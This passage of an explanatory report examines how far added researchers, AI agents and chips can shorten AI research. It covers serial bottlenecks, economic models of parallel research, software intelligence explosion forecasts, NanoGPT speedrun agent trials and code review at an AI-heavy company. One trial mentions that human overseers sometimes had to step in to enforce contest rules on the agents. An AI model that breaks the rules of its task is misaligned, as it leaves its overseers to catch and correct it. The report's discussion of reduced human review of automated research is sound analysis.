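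Other problems seem to have no such shortcut. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each of which changes at every tick according to its neighbours' states. For some rules, no known general method finds the state after a million ticks much faster than working through every tick in order. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* gives physical simulations, sequences of decisions and some reasoning questions as further examples.

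A language model with 100 layers performs about 100 sequential steps per token, one for each layer, so a 200,000-token rollout can form a chain of up to 20 million steps. A thousand rollouts of 200 tokens contain the same number of tokens, but none of them can reliably solve a problem that needs the long chain.

The mathematical basis for the hypothesis includes an unproven conjecture, which most computer scientists believe, that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time have no fast parallel solution. The theory also concerns exact solutions to the hardest cases of a problem. A programmer who recognises a familiar bug doesn't have to trace every step of the program, and a model may find similar shortcuts in many of the tasks it trains on.

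A faster chip solves even a problem with no parallel shortcut sooner, so the hypothesis doesn't set a fixed number of days. It also doesn't establish how long a chain of sequential steps is needed to train a frontier model. Many training recipes may produce a good model, and one with shorter rollouts or fewer updates might work as well, even if some problems the finished model solves require long chains.

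The hypothesis could matter more if developers changed their model designs. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) uses it as a reason to build models that process a sequence strictly in order during training, on data that includes people repeatedly improving code and fixing bugs. Most developers avoid such designs because they prevent chips from processing the parts of a sequence in parallel. The paper concedes that as sequences get longer, little can be done about training time beyond reducing overhead. If these models proved much better at long tasks and developers adopted them, every optimisation step in pretraining would also contain a long serial chain, and adding chips would save less time than it does now.

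## Models of research that cannot all be done at once

The research before a training run is also partly serial, because researchers often need the result of one experiment to design the next.

Running tests in parallel can shorten a search, but it takes more tests in total. In a hypothetical example, researchers want to know how large the weight changes in training can be before the model becomes unstable, and they have narrowed the limit to 1,000 possible values. Each test trains a small model for a week and shows only whether the limit is above or below the value they tried. With one test at a time, they halve the range every week and finish in ten weeks, using 10 tests. With nine at a time, they cut the range to a tenth every week and finish in three weeks, using 27 tests.

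| Tests at once | Weeks | Total tests | Extra tests per week saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | – |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 2.4 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 35 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 937 |

No budget can finish this search in less than a week, because one test takes a week. Even a week is possible only because the researchers can list all 999 tests in advance. Researchers often can't do this, because one result suggests an experiment nobody had thought of. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme could produce human-level AI, similarly says that money speeds up research most when several approaches can run side by side, and less when each problem depends on the solution to another or takes a long time to test.

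### A ceiling on useful staff

The standard economic model of research has no minimum time. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

rate of progress = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here R is the amount of research effort, A is the level of technology and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most one, and a lower value means that researchers duplicate more of each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double the pace. The model sets no upper limit on the pace, so a laboratory with enough researchers could finish any project within a day.

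One possible correction is to let λ fall. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might take the most divisible tasks first, leaving later ones with work that is harder to divide.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, goes further and adds a hard ceiling. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. However many of today's engineers join the team, they won't manage it in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. He therefore replaces R with

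effective research input = the smaller of raw input and parallelization technology

Raw input means researchers, AI agents and chips. Parallelization technology means the tools and methods for dividing work, coordinating it and combining the results. His example from AI is Anthropic's agent teams, in which many AI agents work on one project.

The table applies both models to a hypothetical problem that 100 researchers could solve in a year. In this example, λ is 0.5 and at most 400 people can usefully work on the problem with today's tools.

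| Researchers | Time without a ceiling | Time with a ceiling of 400 | Researcher-years paid for, with the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 months | 12 months | 100 |
| 400 | 6 months | 6 months | 200 |
| 1,600 | 3 months | 6 months | 800 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 months | 6 months | 5,000 |

Above 400 researchers, extra money saves no time until the tools improve.

One of the two bottlenecks Trammell identifies in AI research is the serial depth of experiments. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one. The laboratory can't avoid this bottleneck by testing every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion weights could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models, far too many to store, let alone test.

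The other bottleneck is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Trammell expects the ease of copying AI systems and their notes to greatly raise the limit on how much research can usefully be done at once, but only once. After that, raising the limit further is itself a research problem. He thinks the blind spots that copies share are a severe limitation today, but that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

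The robot factory makes a ceiling hard to deny, but it doesn't show how high the ceiling is. If the tools in the table could support 40,000 researchers instead of 400, the minimum would be 18 days instead of six months. Trammell himself thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than a shortage of ways to organise them. To measure the ceiling, he proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents a fixed period to speed up NanoGPT training, and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping. His full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also proposes studying past improvements to NanoGPT. Researchers could have discovered independent improvements at the same time, but improvements that work only in combination probably had to come one after another.

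### Unlimited compute, limited people

Even with perfect coordination, AI systems may be unable to do some research tasks. Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks and combines their outputs as

R = (average of r^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where r is the output of a single task. The parameter σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well extra output on one task makes up for a lack of output on another. If σ is zero, the task with the least output determines the total. Between zero and one, extra output elsewhere helps, but only up to a point.

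Suppose that AI can do a share a of the tasks and that L human researchers do the rest. If the laboratory has unlimited compute for running AI systems, r becomes infinite on the automated tasks. The exponent (σ − 1)/σ is negative when σ is below one, so those tasks contribute zero to the average. The people all move to the remaining tasks, which raises r there from L to L/(1 − a). The average is therefore (1 − a) × (L/(1 − a))^((σ − 1)/σ), and raising it to the power σ/(σ − 1) gives

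largest possible research output = L/(1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, the ceiling is L/0.1², or 100 times what the people could produce alone. The table shows how much the ceiling changes with the share of tasks automated and with σ.

| Share automated | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 L | 4 L | 5.9 L |
| 90% | 10 L | 100 L | 370 L |
| 99% | 100 L | 10,000 L | 134,000 L |

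The column for σ = 0 follows Amdahl's law, with the human tasks as the serial share. Tadepalli's baseline for σ is 0.61, a value from an Epoch AI model of automation, and he considers anything from 0 to 0.83 possible. With 90% of tasks automated, that range puts the ceiling anywhere from 10 times to several hundred thousand times the human output, so a laboratory can't yet use the formula to work out how much time it could save.

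A laboratory must also run very many AI researchers to get close to the ceiling. In the example with a ceiling of 100 L, AI systems equivalent to 100 times the human staff raise research output to 55 L, and systems equivalent to 1,000 times the staff raise it to 93 L. Progress also speeds up by less than output rises. If λ is 0.5, producing 100 times as much research makes progress only ten times faster, so a 12-month research stage would still take about five weeks.

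*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, an economics paper covering fields from cancer treatment to software, names the same main influences: the share of tasks that AI does, how productive it is at them, and how tight the bottlenecks are. Jones and Tonetti apply similar reasoning to the whole economy and find that growth accelerates remarkably slowly even when machines do most tasks. Tadepalli's model, the AI version, omits an important limit. Its "compute" includes the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that run their experiments.

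Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models the remaining human work more directly. A project consists of E decisions. In a fraction ν of them, the AI agent can't predict what the person in charge wants, so that person has to specify it. People also spend time checking the agent's work, correcting it and dividing the project into pieces, at costs of c_v, c_c and c_d per decision. Total human effort is then

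H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Better agents reduce the human effort needed per decision, but a project twice as large still needs twice as much effort. In Liang's simulations where 30% of decisions were novel, a more capable agent that corrected most of its own mistakes cut the effort per decision from 0.84 units to 0.36, but the total still grew in proportion to the size of the project.

Calendar time grows more slowly, with the square root of the project's size, because a larger project can use a larger team. A hypothetical case shows how a square root can arise. If a project needs 400 days of human work and each person loses one day to coordination for every member of the team, n people finish in 400/n + n days. The fastest team has 20 people and takes 40 days, and adding more people makes the project take longer. If agents halved the human work, the fastest team would have 14 people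 and take 28 days, which is only 29% less time.

Liang's conclusions depend on five assumptions: that decisions are independent, that each is either wholly novel or wholly routine, that checking work means inspecting it, that people know in advance what they want, and that agents don't learn during a project. He calls the equation "essentially bookkeeping", and the simulations show what follows from its assumptions without testing them. He thinks the last assumption is the most likely to make the model fail, because if agents do learn, human effort could grow far more slowly than the project. Automatic tests would also reduce the need for inspection. AI research has many such tests, because each training run measures its own loss, but a low loss doesn't show which experiment to try next.

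### Unlimited researchers, limited compute

The opposite case is a laboratory with as many AI researchers as it wants but no more chips for their experiments. Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, examines it in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that comes from better algorithms alone, without more chips. Davidson takes a formula that economists use for factories, with compute K in place of machinery and L now standing for all research labour, human and AI:

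pace of progress = (0.5 × K^ρ + 0.5 × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Both inputs and the pace are scaled to equal one today. The parameter ρ is 1 − 1/σ. When ρ is negative and labour grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and the pace approaches 0.5^(1/ρ). At ρ = −0.2 this ceiling is 32 times today's pace, which Davidson rounds to 30.

| Research labour, relative to today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
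| 10 times | 2.4 times the pace | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

Most of the possible reduction in research time comes from the first increases in labour. At ρ = −0.2, a thousand times as much labour would cut a year of research to about five weeks, and unlimited labour would cut it to 11 days. At ρ = −0.4, a value Epoch AI had taken from a study of American manufacturing, the year could never fall below about two months.

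Davidson reports that estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He thinks these estimates overstate the bottleneck in AI research. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to machinery changed by a factor of about two, but abundant AI researchers could change it by a factor of many thousands. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods ρ tends to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies reorganise to suit the inputs they have, and fast AI systems might reorganise research within weeks.

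Davidson's strongest argument is that researchers need experiments, not compute itself. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a test model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, so the number of experiments can rise without more chips. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest runs count, and that their number doesn't rise. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world's chips could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence about a laboratory with a thousand times today's labour, because no laboratory has ever been that short of experiments.

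A commenter disputes the formula's starting point. If one slow researcher did all AI research, the same formula would imply that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only about four times faster. Real laboratories are already far more than four times as fast as that researcher would be. The ceiling therefore depends on assuming that labour and compute happen to be in balance today, which nobody has shown.

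Davidson guesses that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software alone could multiply effective training compute by 100,000 within a year, but calls his conclusions a best guess that he could easily change.

This ceiling limits a well-funded laboratory only while it can't get more chips. In Davidson's formula, doubling both labour and compute doubles the pace, and a rich enough company can double them again. Trammell's objection applies here too, because a two-week experiment still takes two weeks when a thousand others run beside it.

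### When AI systems improve their own successors

Spending may also save time indirectly if AI systems that do research improve the software they run on, which would give the laboratory more and better AI researchers from the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that this feedback could outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

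Trammell's ceiling changes the conditions under which this happens. Suppose that research input grows as A^r and parallelization technology as A^p. The level of technology has no natural unit, so one can choose a unit that makes β equal to λ. The standard equation then gives

growth rate of technology ∝ A^(λ × (m − 1)), where m is the smaller of r and p

Growth keeps accelerating only if r and p are both above one. Trammell distinguishes three cases based on p, which nobody has measured. If p is at least as large as r, the ceiling has no effect and the standard result holds. If p is smaller than r but above one, progress still accelerates, but more slowly. If p is exactly one, automation may raise the growth rate, but technology then grows exponentially without accelerating further.

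Researchers have estimated the strength of the feedback without such a ceiling. In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if the efficiency of AI researchers and the range of tasks they can do improve fast enough in combination. He estimates that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient, slightly above the minimum of 2 for acceleration. The same doubling raises the ceiling set by human tasks by a factor of about 11. Progress accelerated in 49% of his simulations, but he warns against treating this as a probability because the data are too poor.

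Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) are more doubtful about the present. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself only if a one-point rise on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain has been 9% since coding agents arrived, though they think it has been rising. If they are right, laboratories still have to keep adding staff and chips to make progress accelerate.

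A better algorithm may not help until the laboratory has trained a new model with it. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Davidson, Forethought, 2025) examines this delay, starting from an estimate that software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Doubling the pace of the whole cycle also means halving the time spent on training. A laboratory can do this by using one doubling in efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute, which takes half the time on the same chips, instead of training a better model as it normally would. The pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five. In an extreme case where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two.

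Runs can therefore shorten as algorithms improve, as long as the laboratory gives up some capability. But halving a run's compute halves its length only while the chips stay busy. Under the Chinchilla rule, the minimum length of a run falls with the square root of its compute, so halving the compute cuts that minimum by 29%. Davidson's spreadsheet model begins with a run of 10²⁹ FLOP. With batches of 4 million tokens, the formula for the shortest run gives a minimum of six days under the shorter of the two delay estimates and 67 days under the longer. The largest batches that Zhang and colleagues' rule allows would reduce the 67 days to less than two. Whether runs can keep shortening depends heavily on whether that rule holds for such large batches.

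The spreadsheet gives much longer delays than one extra doubling in six. It assumes that when AI takes over the research, algorithms are already doubling in efficiency every month, about ten times faster than in early 2025. The table shows how many months pass before the model's equations reach infinity, though real progress would run into some other limit first.

| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, first run of 30 days | Retraining, first run of 100 days |
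|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining makes the acceleration take about twice as long if the first run lasts 30 days, and more than three times as long if it lasts 100 days. Better algorithms make each new day of training more valuable, but at first a few more days add little to the 100 already in the model. In the middle row, the acceleration ends six months earlier if the first run is 70 days shorter. The simpler calculation gives a smaller delay because it assumes that runs have been getting gradually shorter for some time before AI takes over.

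Both calculations leave out ways to make progress without waiting to train a new model from scratch, such as improving an existing model's prompts and tools or making it cheaper to run. Davidson describes the work as a rough research note, and the spreadsheet is best read as a warning that long training runs matter most if automation arrives suddenly.

### Would any slow step remain?

Steve Newman, who wrote *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, defended his doubts about the AI 2027 forecast with an example in the comments. In it, AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. AI is far better than people at 150 of them, somewhat better at 40 and little help with the last ten. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so AI can make research at most 100 times faster.

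Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" has no such gaps, because by definition it can do the whole job of the best human researcher. If a laboratory runs 30 times as many of these systems as it has staff, each 30 times as fast as a person, then even an indivisible activity goes 30 times faster. This is a strong reply to the arithmetic, since Amdahl's law limits the gain from adding workers but not from making them faster.

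Newman's best answer is that speed and numbers help little where AI systems lack judgement. Many fast agents that choose bad experiments may achieve less than a few people who choose good ones. By the end of the exchange, he agreed that he mainly objected to claims about how soon AI could reach the milestone, not to claims about what would happen afterwards.

Greenblatt conceded that shortages of compute could matter a great deal, and the two positions can still conflict over experiments. Suppose that each round of research takes seven days of staff work and 14 days of computing. Researchers who work 30 times faster cut the round from 21 days to a little over 14, which makes research only 1.5 times faster. To achieve the forecast's 25-fold gain, the laboratory would also have to cut the computing from 14 days to about 15 hours, or need far fewer rounds. Greenblatt thinks that much better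 judgement could make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful. He bases this on a guess that the best employees at AI companies already use compute ten times as well as typical ones, and on the assumption that this pattern continues beyond human ability.

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, by Greenblatt and Eli Lifland (one of the forecasters behind AI 2027), describes three imaginary companies that have the same total amount of computing but very different amounts of time and staff.

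| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | typical of a frontier laboratory | mixed, with some of the best | all among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

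AutomatedCorp represents a laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people, which gives them 50 years of working time in one calendar year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argues that anyone who agrees that losing so much time and staff would severely slow a laboratory should expect a similar gain from adding them. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would make about 20 times as much progress as NormalCorp.

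The two changes may not be symmetrical. Larger teams duplicate more work, so Greenblatt and Lifland give AutomatedCorp 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, but SlowCorp only a fifth as many. This amounts to a λ of 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the largest, which makes each change in staff worth a factor of about three.

A more serious objection is that laboratories have already balanced their staff against their chips. A wheat farm with enough water would gain little from having 100 times more, even though it would fail if it lost most of what it had. Greenblatt answers that the computing available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, without becoming useless. But that growth took over a decade, which gave laboratories time to adapt their methods. If labour suddenly became abundant, they would at first still be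 using methods designed for today's balance.

One critic in the comments asks whether researchers could have developed reasoning models by experimenting on models as small as GPT-2, which were probably not capable enough to learn to reason at all. Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for a smaller final model, of about 10²⁵ FLOP, so that more of its experiments would be close to full size. He estimates that this would give up a little over four years of algorithmic progress. The company would recover that in less than three months if it could reach 20 times the normal pace at the smaller scale.

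Greenblatt and Lifland also ask readers of the thought experiment to ignore any advantage or difficulty from having more or less time to run computations, although that time is the bottleneck that matters most for calendar time. Their 20-fold guess is therefore about the value of faster and more numerous researchers when experiments can be divided as needed. If an experiment at AutomatedCorp took two weeks, its researchers would experience the wait as almost two years. They would have a strong reason to look for shorter experiments, but the thought experiment can't show whether they would find them.

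## Interviews with researchers and trials with many AI agents

Mathematical models of research do not establish how much time extra labour would save in practice. A few AI researchers have estimated this saving for their own work, and several groups have tested AI agents on real research problems.

### What five researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five researchers who were current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replaced every employee, while the supply of chips for experiments grew at its usual rate. Each researcher estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone and how much faster AI would progress overall.

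| Researcher | Past project | AI progress overall | Gain from running experiments at smaller scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times faster | 1.5 to 3 times | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 3.3 times | more than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times | 20 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 times over three years of progress, about 3 over ten | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | no estimate | 3 times over three years of progress, 5 to 10 over ten | 15% to 20% |

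Six months of research would shrink to four months at the bottom of this range and to nine days at the top.

Most of the five researchers named the running time of experiments as the main obstacle. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so more labour would not help much. The researchers expected larger gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes longer than running it. Large runs would gain less, because teams usually find the bugs at a small scale first. But small experiments can't always replace large ones. One researcher pointed out that training on human feedback works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2.

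The interviewed researchers disagreed about how much could be gained by choosing experiments better. One thought that competent researchers already choose nearly as well as possible. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, and that AI researchers could therefore gain a lot by picking more of those.

The numbers deserve little weight. The interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. All five were guessing about a situation that nobody had experienced. Researcher 3's estimates for fewer bugs, better design, smaller experiments and better priorities multiply to at least 400, but the researcher expected overall progress to be only 20 times faster. The four gains probably overlap, but the gap is still large. Researchers 4 and 5 disagreed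 about whether the speed-up would shrink or grow over time. The interviews are more useful as descriptions of daily work, especially of the difference between small and large experiments.

### Two years of shortening a 45-minute run

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public record of what researchers achieve when experiments are very short. Contestants train a model with 124 million weights to a fixed loss as fast as they can on eight H100 chips. They may change the training recipe but not the number of chips, so faster times can't come from adding hardware.

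The record time for the NanoGPT speedrun fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to about three minutes in January 2025 and stayed there until July. It then dropped to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. By June 2026 it was 77.34 seconds, about 35 times faster than at the start.

In April 2026, METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the first 77 records, which together had made training 31 times faster. Ideas that contestants imported directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, ideas they adapted made it a further 3.0 times faster, and ideas they invented a further 1.6 times. Many of the useful changes were simple. Switching to FlexAttention, a newly released library for the part of the model that relates words to each other, made training 30% faster. The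 Muon optimiser, by contrast, was an invention. Imported ideas dominated the first 20 records, while a third of the later records were inventions.

The list contains only successes. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026), by one of three students, describes dozens of failed experiments that preceded a change that saved 0.6 seconds. A contestant whom METR interviewed spent about 25 hours on a record that made training 0.7% faster, including 20 hours on ideas that failed. Two prolific contestants each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, some of it from a sponsor. One of them told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute".

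Forethought's interviewees reported nearly the opposite, but they worked on much larger models. People run out of promising ideas before they run out of chips when a test takes two minutes on eight chips, but they may have more ideas than they can test when each test takes two weeks on thousands of chips.

The speedrun's two-year history is also weak evidence of how quickly people could have found these improvements. METR estimates the total human effort at about 1,650 hours, less than a full-time employee works in a year, so a dedicated team could probably have gone faster. But some of the work had to be done in order. One contestant got his ideas by looking for oddities in the weights of the current model, which he could do only after others had finished improving it, and nobody could switch to FlexAttention before it existed.

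### What another one per cent costs

In July 2026, METR used the speedrun to compare what human and AI labour can achieve for the same money. The two people it interviewed had spent about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, then corrected those estimates using the interviews, which gave about 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% improvement costs roughly $2,500 in human labour.

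An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR ran six AI models as agents, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100s for its experiments.

Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and had a horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The horizons depend heavily on the assumed cost of human work:

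| Human labour per 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents did not save much calendar time either. If Opus 4.8 spent at a steady rate, it reached $3,300 after about 40 hours of continuous work. A person would need about 21 hours, or two to three working days, for the same 1.3% improvement. METR thinks its agents ran too many experiments, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs, so a better setup could lower the cost considerably.

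But spending more on the same agent quickly stopped helping. METR compares agents to apple pickers who quickly strip the branches they can reach, leaving almost nothing for a second picker of the same height. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and would accept changes accounting for only about half of GPT-5.5's gain and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

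### Ten thousand runs

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger attempt. The company had two agents, Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, work for two weeks on another track of the contest. This track counts optimisation steps instead of seconds, and contestants may change little besides the optimiser and its settings. The agents made about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours of H200 chip time, equal to about 42 chips running continuously for two weeks.

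The two agents lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, or 2%. That figure understates their work, because they had also set records in earlier sessions before human contestants overtook them. But they regained the lead by building on methods those contestants had published. In one session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the starting recipe. The company concluded that the agents were good at tuning and combining methods but needed new human ideas to keep making progress.

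More chips would not have prevented many of the delays. In its first session, Claude Code stopped for a total of about 22 hours to wait for instructions, although it had been told to continue. Codex rarely stopped, but it spent hours adjusting the same settings. It took 74 hours to get from one successful method to a close variant. People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

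Prime Intellect calls its setup a lower bound on what agents could do, and a later result supports that. In June 2026, an AI system from the company Recursive cut the main record from 79.7 seconds to 77.34 (Wang 2026). This 3% improvement was twice that of METR's best agent, so newer models may have longer horizons than those METR measured.

### The same problem with more agents

None of these attempts varied the number of agents, so they don't show how much time a second or tenth agent saves. Few published trials vary the number and also measure elapsed time. The most informative is in *AIRA2* (2026), by Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, mainly at Meta. They ran one, two, four or eight agents for 72 hours on each of 30 past machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent had its own H200 chip. Whenever an agent finished a solution, the system added it to a shared collection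 and gave the agent an earlier solution to improve or two to combine.

The table gives the average share of human competitors that the agents would have beaten. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points.

| Agents | After 3 hours | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3% | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| 4 | 56.9% | 71.2% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 59.9% | 71.8% | 76.0% |
| 8, without sharing solutions | 54.7% | 64.0% | 65.2% |

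Four agents did as well in three hours as one agent did in 24, using half as many chip-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that a single agent tends to get stuck improving one kind of solution, while several agents explore a wider range. Going from four agents to eight helped slightly at first but made no clear difference after 24 hours. Eight agents that did not share their solutions ended up doing about as well as one agent working alone.

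Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted a formula to these results. If P is the score in per cent, N the number of agents and t the time in hours, then

P/(100 − P) = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

with logarithms to base 10. Holding the score constant and solving for t turns the formula into a time-cost curve. The next table does this for the score that one agent reaches in 24 hours.

| Agents | Time needed | Total agent-hours | Extra agent-hours per hour saved |
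|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 24 | – |
| 2 | 8.1 hours | 16 | none (total falls) |
| 4 | 4.0 hours | 16 | none (total falls slightly) |
| 8 | 2.4 hours | 19 | 2.2 |
| 16 (beyond the data) | 1.7 hours | 27 | 10 |

The first few agents save both time and money. After that, each further hour saved costs more, as in most of the other time-cost curves. Hambardzumyan and colleagues chose a formula in which enough agents can reach any score almost instantly, so it can't be used to find a minimum time. But training and testing a single solution to one of these competitions can take hours. The number of chips also grew with the number of agents, so the trial doesn't separate the value of extra agents from that of extra chips.

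Other trials kept the agents the same and added chips. *AutoScientists* (2026) reports that the same team of agents completed experiments 2.18 times faster with four chips than with one. METR noticed informally that agents spent their budgets about twice as fast when they could run experiments in parallel on several servers, because they waited less between experiments.

SkyPilot's *scaling autoresearch* reports a bigger speed-up, from a trial in which one agent improved the training script of a small model. With 16 chips, the agent took about 8 hours to reach a loss that would have taken about 72 hours on one chip. It could test six model widths at once, instead of in six rounds, and pick the best. But SkyPilot makes software for running jobs on many chips, and it simulated the one-chip result instead of measuring it.

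Adding agents gives less consistent results. *AutoScientists* also projects that nine agents would finish about 3.25 times faster than two if their work were perfectly parallel. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four parallel agents helped on three of four tasks. On one of these, a programming contest problem, they raised the average best score by 21%. They brought no gain on the fourth task, which was to improve the training of a small model. Their progress also slowed as they worked, even when they could communicate. On one task, a team whose members periodically discarded their working history ended 15% ahead of the parallel agents.

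These trials used at most nine agents, so they offer little guidance for a laboratory that could run thousands. Trammell's proposed test with ever larger groups would be more useful.

### Twice the code for the same reviewers

One of Forethought's interviewees worried that adding AI workers might create more work, because they would have to review each other's code, much as Brooks's law predicts for people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar at a software company studied from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer gave its engineers a year to double the number of pull requests each completed per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product.

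The company reached the target in the tenth month. Developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, while spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 a month for each developer. Adopting AI raised output by only about 12%, and most of the gain came as people used the tools more. Other things at the company were changing too, so in their most cautious estimate, he and his colleagues attribute a rise of about 1.5 times to AI. The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the extra output was not just the same work split into smaller pieces.

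The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer. The company still completed more changes each month. A laboratory can likewise release models more often without finishing any one of them sooner.

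By contrast, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones. It suggests that people may give some agents simpler tasks, which need less review. The comparison by He and colleagues is more convincing on this point because it accounts for the author and size of each change, although AI-written changes may still have been more complex in ways they could not measure.

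The company saved time partly by letting AI systems review code. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterward, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But that measure misses slower problems, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The same practice may be spreading in AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public software projects for AI research and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not an AI had written the code. A laboratory that reduces human review of its training code could move faster, but an unnoticed mistake could ruin a whole training run.

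## Records of training runs, data centres and chip supply

Frontier developers have had fast-growing budgets for years, but they have spent most of the money on larger models rather than on finishing training sooner, and training runs have become longer.

### Bigger budgets, longer runs

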